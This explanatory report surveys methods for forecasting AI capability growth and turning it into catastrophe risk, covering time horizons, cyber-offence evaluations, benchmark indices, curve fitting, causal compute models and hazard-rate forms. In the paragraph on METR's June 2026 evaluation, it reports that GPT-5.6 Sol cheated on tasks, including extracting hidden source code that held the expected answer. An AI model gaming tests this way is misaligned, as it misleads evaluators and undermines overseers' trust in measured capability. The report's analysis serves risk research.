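Two organisations have adapted METR's method to cybersecurity, which is more directly linked to harm than software engineering in general. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses self-contained tasks in which an AI must find and exploit a weakness in a test system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates of the time needed for the rest. The paper reports 80 percent horizons, measured with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per task.

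In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were the start of a faster trend.

Leaving out any one of the earlier models gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the February estimate does not depend on a single model. But this range covers only one source of error. AISI's revision from 8 months to 4.7 was more than three times the width of that range.

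The ceiling effect is severe in AISI's tasks. Only six take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

The token limit makes models comparable, but it also restricts their performance. In larger exercises, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably have kept improving with more. A real attacker could also use more tokens.

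Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, ran a similar study with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports estimated doubling times of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. With a budget of 2 million tokens, the best models had a 50 percent horizon of about three hours. Raising the budget to 10 million tokens increased the horizon of one of them, GPT-5.3 Codex, from 3.1 hours to 10.5. The larger budget alone raised the horizon as much as ten months of progress would at a doubling time of 5.7 months.

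| Tasks and success rate | Source | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 50% | METR | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Software, 50% | METR | from 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Software, 50% | METR | from 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Cyber, 80% | AISI | late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Cyber, 50% | The Decoder, on Lyptus | from 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
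| Cyber, 50% | The Decoder, on Lyptus | from 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

The two recent cyber estimates are fairly close, considering that the teams used different tasks and success rates, but small differences in doubling time compound. Over three years, a doubling time of 4.7 months multiplies the horizon by about 200, one of 5.7 months by about 80, and AISI's earlier estimate of 8 months by about 23.

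### A combined index and a measure of prediction

The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks so that it does not rely on one kind of task. Epoch AI jointly estimates the benchmarks' difficulty and the models' ability from the pattern of results. Unlike hours of human work, the index's points have no meaning outside it.

In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for GPT-6 Astra. In a September data insight, Epoch had put the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain is a little over four months of progress at that rate.

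METR relied heavily on this index in its 11-week study of Anthropic. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) reports that METR plotted scores for Anthropic's models, including three unreleased ones that outperformed every public model, and that the line became about twice as steep around October 2025. METR's range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times.

The unreleased models made a real difference to this result. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Most people outside the companies have only the public scores.

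Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* examines four measures of capability and finds that progress sped up on three of them, around the time developers began training models to reason at length. The exception was an index built from WeirdML, a coding benchmark that gives a model five attempts and no outside tools. A straight line fitted that index best.

The agreement between the Epoch index and METR's horizon may not confirm either one. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, warns that both could share the same measurement error, because the choice of benchmarks depends partly on what current models can do. The WeirdML result gives some support to this warning, although Epoch suggests the result may instead arise because recent training has not focused on such restricted conditions.

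OpenAI proposes measuring capability by pretraining loss, which doesn't depend on tasks. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The loss is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on the company's own code, which it kept out of training. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

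METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) calculates from these data that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and less to automation.

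Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over the same interval, METR's time horizon rose about 90-fold, from about four minutes to about six hours. Most of that progress came from training after pretraining and from letting models reason before answering, which loss does not capture. A risk model driven by loss would have shown almost no growth in danger over those years.

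The acceleration in loss could also be partly an artefact, a possibility Ord has raised. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits having little held-out data, and that OpenAI may not have corrected the figures for a change in how its models split text into tokens. Microsoft has since reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, using the same data and way of splitting text, so its figure is directly comparable with OpenAI's. Other developers can't yet make the same comparison.

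Some text is also inherently unpredictable, so loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. A drop in loss from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.6, but only a fifth if it were 0.3.

OpenAI expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. It nonetheless suggests that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can monitor AI better. Such a limit could be useful even if nobody knows how loss relates to danger, but a modeller could not use it to determine the hazard rate when a company reaches it.

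### How the vertical axis changes the curve

Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, so a claim that capability is growing exponentially depends on what someone chose to plot. Degrees Celsius are equal units, because a step from 10 to 20 is the same rise in temperature as a step from 20 to 30.

Suppose an AI's 50 percent horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months. The last column below shows the AI's chance of completing a task that takes a human eight hours, calculated with the earlier logistic curve and β still at 0.6.

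| Years elapsed | Horizon | Doublings so far | Success on 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0 | 14% |
| 1 | 8 hours | 3 | 50% |
| 2 | 64 hours | 6 | 86% |
| 3 | 512 hours | 9 | 97% |

For the same AI, the horizon grows exponentially, the number of doublings grows linearly, and the success rate follows an S-shaped curve that has nearly levelled off by the third year. A modeller could also plot 2 raised to the power of the horizon in hours, which would grow super-exponentially, but this measure has no obvious use.

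When a modeller links capability to hazard, the result depends heavily on which measure of capability is used. A hazard rate proportional to the horizon rises 512-fold in three years, while one proportional to the success rate on eight-hour tasks rises about sevenfold. The measurements support both assumptions equally well, so choosing between them requires an argument about how the harm would happen.

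Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data for 26 AIs to test whether equal multiples of the horizon represent equal gains in ability. METR's logistic curve relies on the assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans take. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve that can rise at different speeds over different ranges but never fall. Their fuller model also gives each task its own difficulty, since two tasks of the same length can differ greatly, and allows for similarities between related tasks.

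One analysis found that task difficulty barely changes between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes and rises roughly in a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. By METR's estimates, the horizon of OpenAI's leading models rose from 4 minutes to 40 between March 2023 and December 2024. Most of that rise falls between 2 and 30 minutes, so it probably overstates how much the models improved.

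The evidence for the new curve is good but not overwhelming. Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Their models beat the standard one on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the improvement comes from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual AIs, the difference is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and for the strongest AIs, the new and old curves are nearly the same.

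The reanalysis leaves the overall trend intact. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimates of ability directly, rescaled to fit METR's chart, the points almost matched METR's horizons. METR's points may therefore be a better guide to general ability on these tasks than to the length of task an AI can do. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for difficulty to keep rising in a straight line for longer tasks. Another flat stretch would make the horizon rise sharply with little gain in ability, and a steep one would make real progress look slow.

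### Access, intent and defences

Even a perfect measure of capability would leave out much of what determines harm. AISI's larger cyber exercises use small simulated company networks that nobody is defending, and the AI starts with access already gained. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one exercise in 6 of 10 attempts and another in 3 of 10. AISI says its results do not show how these abilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems.

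The danger from misuse also depends on who can use a model. A developer can keep its strongest system from the public, but similar abilities tend to spread. Lyptus estimates that open-source models trail closed ones by about 5.7 months on cyber tasks. This lag equals its estimate of the recent doubling time for time horizons, so open models have horizons about half as long. Releasing one capable open model could raise the hazard rate sharply even if the best AI had not improved.

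METR and AISI test what an AI can do when asked, not what people or the AI intend to do. For misuse, a modeller also needs to know how many people would ask for something catastrophic, and there's no reason for that number to double every few months. Loss of control depends on what an AI does without being asked, which a time horizon doesn't measure.

Defenders also use AI, and AISI notes that they have reported significant advances in finding weaknesses with recent models. As a rough illustration, suppose the hazard depends on the ratio of attackers' to defenders' horizons, and defenders start using each new model six months after attackers do. With a constant doubling time of 4.7 months, attackers' horizon would always be 2.4 times as long as defenders', so the hazard would stay constant. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same delay would eventually make attackers' horizon eight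 times as long.

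## Choosing between curves: simplicity, fit and forecast accuracy

Several growth curves are compatible with the same capability data, so modellers usually fit more than one and compare the results. The curve that fits past measurements most closely often gives a poor forecast. AI researchers also have few measurements to fit curves to. When METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its task suite, it had new time horizons for only 14 AIs.

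### Overfitting

Every extra parameter gives a curve another way to bend. A quadratic, y = a + bt + ct², includes every straight line as the special case where c is zero, so the best quadratic always fits the data at least as well as the best line. But some of the extra bending is overfitting, meaning that it follows measurement errors that will not recur in later data.

Suppose the time horizon of the best AI doubles exactly every four months, and an evaluator measures it at five dates four months apart. The true number of doublings since the first date is 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, but because of small errors the evaluator records 0.2, 0.8, 2.3, 2.7 and 4.1. Eight months after the last measurement, the true number is 6.

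| Curve | Parameters | Squared error on the five measurements | Forecast eight months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 0.26 | 5.9 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 0.24 | 6.4 |
| Quartic (up to t⁴) | 5 | 0 | 38.8 |

The quartic passes through every measurement and overestimates the later horizon by a factor of more than seven billion.

One remedy is to charge a penalty for each parameter. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) both do this:

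AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of observations, and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed data are under the fitted curve. Lower scores are better. BIC has the heavier penalty when there are eight or more observations. In the example, the straight line beats the quadratic by 1.6 points on AIC and 1.3 on BIC, because the quadratic's slightly better fit does not offset the penalty for a third parameter. The quartic still wins on both because its error is zero, which sends its score to negative infinity. These formulas work badly when a curve has nearly as many parameters as there are data points, and AI trend data are often close to that.

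Another remedy is to score curves on data that were not used to fit them. In a leave-one-out test, the modeller removes one observation, fits the curve to the rest, checks how well it predicts the removed one, and repeats this for every observation. Most of the removed observations have neighbours on both sides, so the test mainly measures how well a curve estimates values between known points.

An expanding-window test is closer to real forecasting. The modeller fits each curve to the early data, scores its predictions of later data, then adds the next observation and repeats. A straight line fitted to the first four measurements above forecasts 3.75 doublings for the fifth date, where the recorded value is 4.1. A cubic fits those four measurements perfectly but forecasts zero doublings for the fifth date.

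### Eight curves and four measures of capability

Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, using an expanding-window test published in April 2026. The measures were Epoch's Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50 percent time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and the WeirdML index. Epoch fitted eight curves to each. In the table, y is the measure and t is the number of years since the first observation.

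| Curve | Equation | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | 2 |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | 4 |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two that meet at a break, chosen by BIC | 2 or 4 |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | 3 |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | 3 |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | 4 |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | 3 |
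| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | 3 |

These names describe the measure as Epoch plotted it. For METR's data, y is the logarithm of the time horizon, so the single line means that the time horizon grows exponentially, and the exponential curve means that it grows double-exponentially.

Epoch also prepared each dataset in four ways. One version kept only models that set a new record, and another kept the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily values, one by carrying the last record forward and the other by drawing a line between records. That made 128 combinations of measure, dataset and curve. The tests began with data up to January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the Capabilities Index, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML.

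With so many combinations, an analyst could easily find a scoring method that favours a preferred curve. Epoch calculated errors over several forecast periods, from the next data point up to 12 months, but chose the six-month error as its main score in advance. It then checked whether the winner depended on a few observations by dropping each observation in turn from the model-release datasets, and each continuous block covering 10 percent of the data from the daily datasets. Epoch added any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5 percent of these trials to a set of best-performing curves. It describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

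The reasoning split did best across the three measures where progress sped up. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. The single line did best only on WeirdML, which had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect. The conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

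The result is good evidence that progress sped up on these measures, but much weaker evidence about how it will continue. On each of the three measures, several curves that keep accelerating also performed well, and Epoch says it cannot pin down a precise growth rate. Six months is a short test for a model that has to forecast years ahead. All the test data come from a period of about two years with one large change in it, so any curve that bent upwards at the right time would score well, whether or not the bending continues.

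The reasoning split may also have benefited from hindsight, because Epoch knew about reasoning models when it drew up the list of curves. An expanding-window test cannot remove that advantage. None of the eight curves levels off at a ceiling, so the comparison could not show whether such a curve would forecast better.

### Four shapes that fit METR's data equally well

Epoch treated each time horizon as a data point. Moss, in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, instead fitted a single model to the AIs' results on individual tasks. The model estimates an ability for each AI and, like Nguyen and Fithian's, a separate difficulty for each task. Moss made ability follow one of four curves over time: a straight line (which means the time horizon grows exponentially), a quadratic, a power law or an S-shaped curve with a ceiling.

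The analysis is Bayesian, so it starts with a probability distribution for each parameter, the prior, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. Moss scored the four versions by leave-one-out cross-validation, adding up the logarithms of the probabilities that each version assigned to each result when it was left out of the fit. The totals differed by at most about six points, which is very little across thousands of task results, but the forecasts were much further apart.

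| Curve for ability | Mean date for a one-month horizon | Mean date for a 125-year horizon | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |

The table omits the S-shaped curve because it almost never reached either horizon. The straight line reaches a one-month horizon 10 months later than the quadratic, and a 125-year horizon 31 months later. Going from one month to 125 years is a 1,500-fold increase, or about 10.6 doublings. The straight line takes almost four years to cover this at Moss's estimated doubling time of 4.3 months, while the quadratic takes about two years.

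Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. The posterior for that date barely moved from the prior, so anyone who fits such a curve to these data gets back roughly the date they assumed. The power law did provide some information, because it allowed growth either faster or slower than exponential, and the data gave no support to slower growth.

Leave-one-out scores may make the four shapes look more alike than they are. In models of this kind, the missing observation is normally one AI's result on one task. The AI's results on the other tasks still show how able it is, so the shape of the trend over time hardly affects the prediction. Leaving out all the newest AIs, as an expanding-window test does, would test the curves harder. The intervals in the table are also too narrow, as Moss acknowledges, because the model treats the human task times as exact.

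METR staff replied that their data go back to 2019 and that the more curved shapes would probably not fit the earlier years well. They expected a straight line and a power law with a slight upward bend to fit best over the whole period. When Moss refitted the curves to all the data, the scores were even closer, with a spread of about three points, but with the older models included, the trend had a visible kink that no single smooth curve fitted well. Moss considers the recent data preferable for forecasting, partly because they begin at about the time of the kink. That is reasonable if whatever changed in 2024 is still driving progress, but using only those data discards most of the evidence about how often the trend changes.

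The two sides also disagreed about 80 percent horizons. Moss had claimed that METR overstated them by about a factor of ten, because the hardest tasks of a given length pull down the average success rate. METR's staff explained that their method already captures much of this effect, and a separate Bayesian model by a statistician who works with METR had estimated recent 80 percent horizons at twice METR's figures. Moss withdrew part of the claim. In Moss's tables, allowing for the hard tasks delays the forecast date of a 125-year horizon at 80 percent success by 10 to 20 months, depending on the curve, while switching from the quadratic to the straight line delays it by 44 months.

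### A sigmoid forecast and what happened next

Others have argued more firmly for the S-shaped curve. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, which first appeared in February 2026 and became a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, fits a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) to METR's time horizons. The fitted curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down, is in the past.

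The paper also has a more elaborate model that splits capability into base ability and reasoning. Each follows its own S-curve, and the model multiplies the two. In this model, reasoning models account for the recent rise, and their contribution soon reaches its own inflection point. The team proves that the model leads to a slowdown, but the proof relies on multiplying the parts. The model also assumes that each part levels off unless another breakthrough arrives, so the plateau is mostly an assumption. The team accepts that only knowledge of the field can settle whether a new breakthrough is coming.

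The comparison with METR's exponential was weak for three reasons, all of which the team acknowledges. First, the team scored the curves on the same data it had used to fit them. Second, the new models had more parameters, which helps any curve in an in-sample test like this. Third, METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while the team fitted its simple sigmoid to the horizon in minutes and compared the two using errors in minutes. On that measure, a 10 percent miss on a 300-minute horizon adds 900 to the squared error, while a 100 percent miss on a 4-minute horizon adds only 16. Most of the exponential growth before 2025 took place at horizons so short that they barely affect the score.

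METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a further reason to distrust such fits. The early part of a logistic curve is nearly exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different fitted ceilings. In the earlier table of growth curves, the exponential and the logistic differed by only about 1 percent after two years, and no time horizon is measured that accurately.

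Later data can contradict a sigmoid forecast. A logistic curve's inflection point is at half its ceiling, so a horizon that has passed it can at most double. The highest horizon in METR's January 2026 table was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. A fitted curve that had already passed its inflection point would have a ceiling below 640 minutes (just under 11 hours), even if it reached 320 minutes at that model.

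METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, published on February 20, was about 12 hours. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026) notes that the next model released after the analysis had already departed from the forecast. That single estimate is not decisive, because its interval is very wide. Claude Mythos Preview, added in May, was stronger evidence against the forecast. The Decoder gives its horizon as at least 16 hours but notes that only five of the 228 tasks are that long.

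The next result was much less clear. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's standard rule counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The lowest and highest figures are 4.6 doublings apart, or well over a year and a half of progress at Moss's doubling time. METR did not consider any of the three robust. A reader could have taken the lowest as a sign of the levelling off that a sigmoid predicts, or the highest as a sign of super-exponential growth.

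By November, recent models were completing week-long tasks, which is hard to reconcile with an 11-hour ceiling, and Newsroom America describes METR's updated trend as still exponential. The simple sigmoid has failed, but the two-part model is harder to judge because its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, leaving only a few months of data that could distinguish the two. Those data show no sign of a plateau on METR's checkable tasks.

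Progress may be slower on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) compares forecasts with OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. From June to October, the length of task that models completed with 80 percent success grew far more slowly than either the AI 2027 scenario or extrapolations of METR's chart implied. The data cover only four months, and they show slower growth rather than a plateau. Still, a curve that performs best on METR's tasks could give bad forecasts for the kind of work that matters to a risk model.

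### Models built from causes

Curve fitting uses only the past values of the thing being forecast. A causal model describes what drives the growth and how those drivers are expected to change. Astral Codex Ten recommends causal models wherever people understand the process, and gives epidemics as an example. A forecaster who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can estimate when cases will level off, long before the slowdown appears in the case numbers.

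Astral Codex Ten suggests using Lindy's law for a process nobody understands. The law assumes that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. If a trend has lasted T years, one version of the rule gives a chance of s/(T + s) that it ends within the next s years. If the present era of AI scaling began in 2019, it has lasted seven years and has a 22 percent chance of ending within the next two under this rule.

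That figure depends on what counts as the last change. If the trend instead began with the first reasoning model in September 2024, it was 20 months old when the post appeared, and the chance of another change within two years was 55 percent. The rule also does not predict whether the trend would slow down or speed up.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a proper causal model, in which computing power drives the time horizon. They start from two equations:

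Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the computing power used for training, and A measures how efficiently algorithms use it. F is an unspecified function. The second equation is the research equation from the economics of ideas, with research labour replaced by E, the computing power used for experiments.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ/A^β. This rate can only be steady if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as E. If training and experimental computing power both grow at a rate g, the growth rate of the time horizon is

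g_Y = ε(1 + λ/β)g

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 percent. Over 2019 to 2025, both the horizon and computing power grew at roughly constant rates, so ε must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

The historical record alone is weak support for this, because any two quantities that grow exponentially are proportional in this sense, whether or not one causes the other. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked at two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms but used different amounts of training compute. If ε is constant, plotting the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of compute should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope.

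The relationship was nearly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude of compute. After allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained 91 percent of the remaining variation in 30 data points. Correcting for models that had not used their compute optimally raised this to 95 percent. The line flattened slightly at the top, and most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive.

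They then used OpenAI's projections of its spending on computing power, in which spending grows at the historical pace until about 2028 and then more slowly. A one-month horizon at 50 percent success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent success, the delay is seven years.

More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the doublings needed to reach them happen at the slower rate. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months for 28 months, and every 14 months after that. A milestone six doublings away takes 56 months instead of 42, a delay of 14 months. One ten doublings away takes 112 months instead of 70, a delay of 42 months. No curve fitted to data from before the slowdown would show this. The gradual flattening would follow from the investment plans, without anyone having to choose an S-curve.

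The model's weakest assumption is that computing power is the only input that limits research. This rules out the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the model would stop being accurate once such a loop took hold. In an appendix they add human researchers as a second input, which leaves the result unchanged if the number of researchers grows at about the same rate as computing power.

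METR's study of Anthropic suggests that the assumption may already be failing. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up at the company. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. It also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional than it was. The study covers only one company and does not show a self-sustaining loop, but it means that a forecast based on computing power alone could be too slow even if the spending projections are right.

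Causal reasoning can also get the timing wrong. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argued in early 2026 that horizons were growing about tenfold a year because developers were rapidly increasing the share of computing power spent on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, because the share could not keep rising so quickly once it was large. The mechanism makes sense, but the doubling time reported in November was 3.6 months, which is still tenfold growth a year.

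Expert judgement did no better on the pace of automated research. Mowshowitz recalls in "AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027" that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate was about 2 times. Causal models depend on inputs like these, so even a better-structured model can be wrong if the guesses behind it are bad.

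With a causal model, modellers can see when an assumption fails. If growth in computing power slows and growth in the time horizon doesn't, Whitfill and colleagues' model is wrong, and a modeller knows which equation to change. If a quadratic forecasts badly, the modeller can only fit another curve.

### When a simple curve hides a break

A straight line through the logarithm of the horizon has only two parameters, so it is a sensible choice for a few noisy measurements and a forecast of a year or so. But the modeller must also choose where the line starts, which in effect adds a hidden parameter. As a rough test using METR's figures, the table below extends each trend by one year from the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025.

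| Assumption | Time horizon in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sigmoid past its inflection point | below 11 hours |
| Exponential, fitted to data from 2019 | 19 hours |
| Exponential, fitted to data from 2023 | 37 hours |
| Exponential, fitted to data from 2024 | 91 hours |

The reported figure of about a working week, or 40 hours, is closest to the exponential fitted to data from 2023. The figure is only approximate and comes from a newer set of tasks, so it cannot reliably distinguish between forecasts of 37 and 91 hours. It is evidence against the sigmoid and, less strongly, against the long-run line, which was fitted to the most data and averaged two different rates of growth.

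A sudden change in growth rate is easy to mistake for a smooth acceleration. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months for four years and then every three and a half months for two. On a log scale, this path is a broken line. A quadratic that matches the line at the start, the break and the end stays within about 1.1 doublings of it throughout, or a factor of about 2.1. METR's estimate for one early version of GPT-4 has a similar margin of error, at 3.6 minutes with an interval from 1.6 to 7.5. If both curves are extended for another three years, the quadratic ends 4.3 doublings above the broken line, which makes its horizon about 20 times as long.

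Modellers cannot choose between the two curves by fit alone, so they have to rely on other evidence. A known change in how developers build AI, such as the arrival of reasoning models, supports a break followed by steady growth at the new rate. Evidence that each improvement speeds up the next supports a curve whose growth rate keeps rising. By late 2026 there is some evidence of both, and modellers who use only one curve fix the long-range forecast by that choice, before they fit any data.

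Breaks can also keep a trend going when every part of it levels off. Astral Codex Ten describes how the airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, from propellers to turbojets and ramjets, each of which improved and then reached its limit. A sigmoid fitted to propeller aircraft could have predicted their limit correctly and still badly underestimated how fast later aircraft would fly. The record stopped rising at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next kind of engine.

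## Turning capability into danger: forms for the hazard rate

Modellers can use time horizons to help choose a growth curve, but there have been no AI catastrophes to provide data for choosing the rule that converts capability into a hazard rate. They choose that rule by argument, and the main candidates have different implications even for whether faster progress raises or lowers the total risk.

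### A constant hazard while AI runs

The simplest form is a constant hazard rate. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models a society that runs an advanced AI for T years. During that time, consumption per person grows at a rate g and the hazard rate stays at h, so the chance of surviving is e^(−hT). Jones sets growth at 10 percent a year and the hazard of extinction at either 1 or 2 percent a year, and calls the two hazard values "completely made up".

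Society should keep running the AI while a year of life is worth less than g/h times a year's consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times annual consumption per person. With a 1 percent hazard, g/h is 10, so society should start the AI and run it until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times annual consumption. With a 2 percent hazard, g/h is 5, which is already below six, so society should never start it.

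How long to continue at a 1 percent annual risk of extinction depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, the best choice is 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer with a 33 percent chance of extinction. If wellbeing levels off faster, at a rate economists consider standard, the best choice is 4.5 years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction. Jones presents the model as a way to study these trade-offs rather than a source of answers. That seems right, since doubling one of its invented numbers changes the best choice from 40 years to zero.

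A constant hazard also makes catastrophe certain if the AI runs for ever. At 1 percent a year, the chance of survival is 37 percent after one century and 0.7 percent after five. Permanent survival is possible only if the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough to keep the cumulative hazard H finite. If the rate starts at 1 percent a year and shrinks by 2 percent every year, H never exceeds about 0.5, and the chance of surviving for ever is about 61 percent. If it falls only in proportion to 1/t, H grows without limit and catastrophe is again certain.

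That certainty can be very remote, however. If the hazard is 1 percent divided by the number of years elapsed, the chance of catastrophe reaches one half after about 10^30 years. For a modeller interested in the next decade or century, how large H gets by then matters much more than whether it is finite.

A constant hazard rate is attractive mainly because it has only one parameter. Its main weakness is that it doesn't depend on capability, so under this form an AI that has made everybody 55 times richer is exactly as dangerous per year as it was at the start. Jones also leaves out safety research, which could lower the hazard over time.

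### State hazard and step hazard

T in Jones's model measures the years that the AI runs, but it also measures progress, because each year adds the same proportional gain in consumption. The 1 percent risk could therefore apply to each year or to each 10 percent gain. If growth doubled to 20 percent a year, society would become 55 times richer in 20 years instead of 40. The chance of extinction over that period would fall from 33 to 18 percent if the risk applies to each year, but would stay at 33 percent if it applies to each 10 percent gain.

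A state hazard builds up over time, while a step hazard, sometimes called transition risk, depends on how much capability increases. Gan, who credits the distinction to a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives a reason for expecting both from AI. The longer a deployed model is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model creates a system with properties nobody yet knows, and that danger depends on how far the model advances the capability frontier. Slowing development therefore adds months of state hazard but leaves the step hazard of a given capability gain the same. A pause stops the step hazard but not the state hazard.

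*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), the most detailed analysis of the two, starts with pure state hazard, in which the hazard rate is a function of the technology level, h(A). Here A covers all technology, including vaccines and disease detection as well as dangerous inventions, so h(A) can rise or fall as A increases.

They then stop measuring the hazard along the calendar and measure it along the path of technology. If technology advances at speed v, a small step dA takes a time of dA/v. The hazard collected during that step is h(A)/v × dA, and the total is

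H = ∫ h(A)/v dA

The speed is in the denominator, so moving faster through any range of technology lowers the total hazard accumulated there. In an invented example, technology spends ten years in an early stage with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, then 20 years in a dangerous stage with a hazard of 2 percent a year, and is safe after that. Doubling the speed halves the length of both stages.

| Years elapsed | Chance of catastrophe so far, normal speed | Chance of catastrophe so far, double speed |
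|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 15 | 10% | 18% |
| 20 | 19% | 18% |
| 30 and after | 34% | 18% |

For almost 20 years, the cumulative chance of survival is lower in the faster world than in the slower one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that people living through an acceleration could easily conclude that it had lowered the odds of survival, even though it had raised them over the whole path.

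If the hazard never falls fast enough for H to be finite, catastrophe is certain at the original speed, so going faster can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged. Stopping at any level with a positive hazard guarantees a catastrophe eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and enough repeats would presumably end in disaster.

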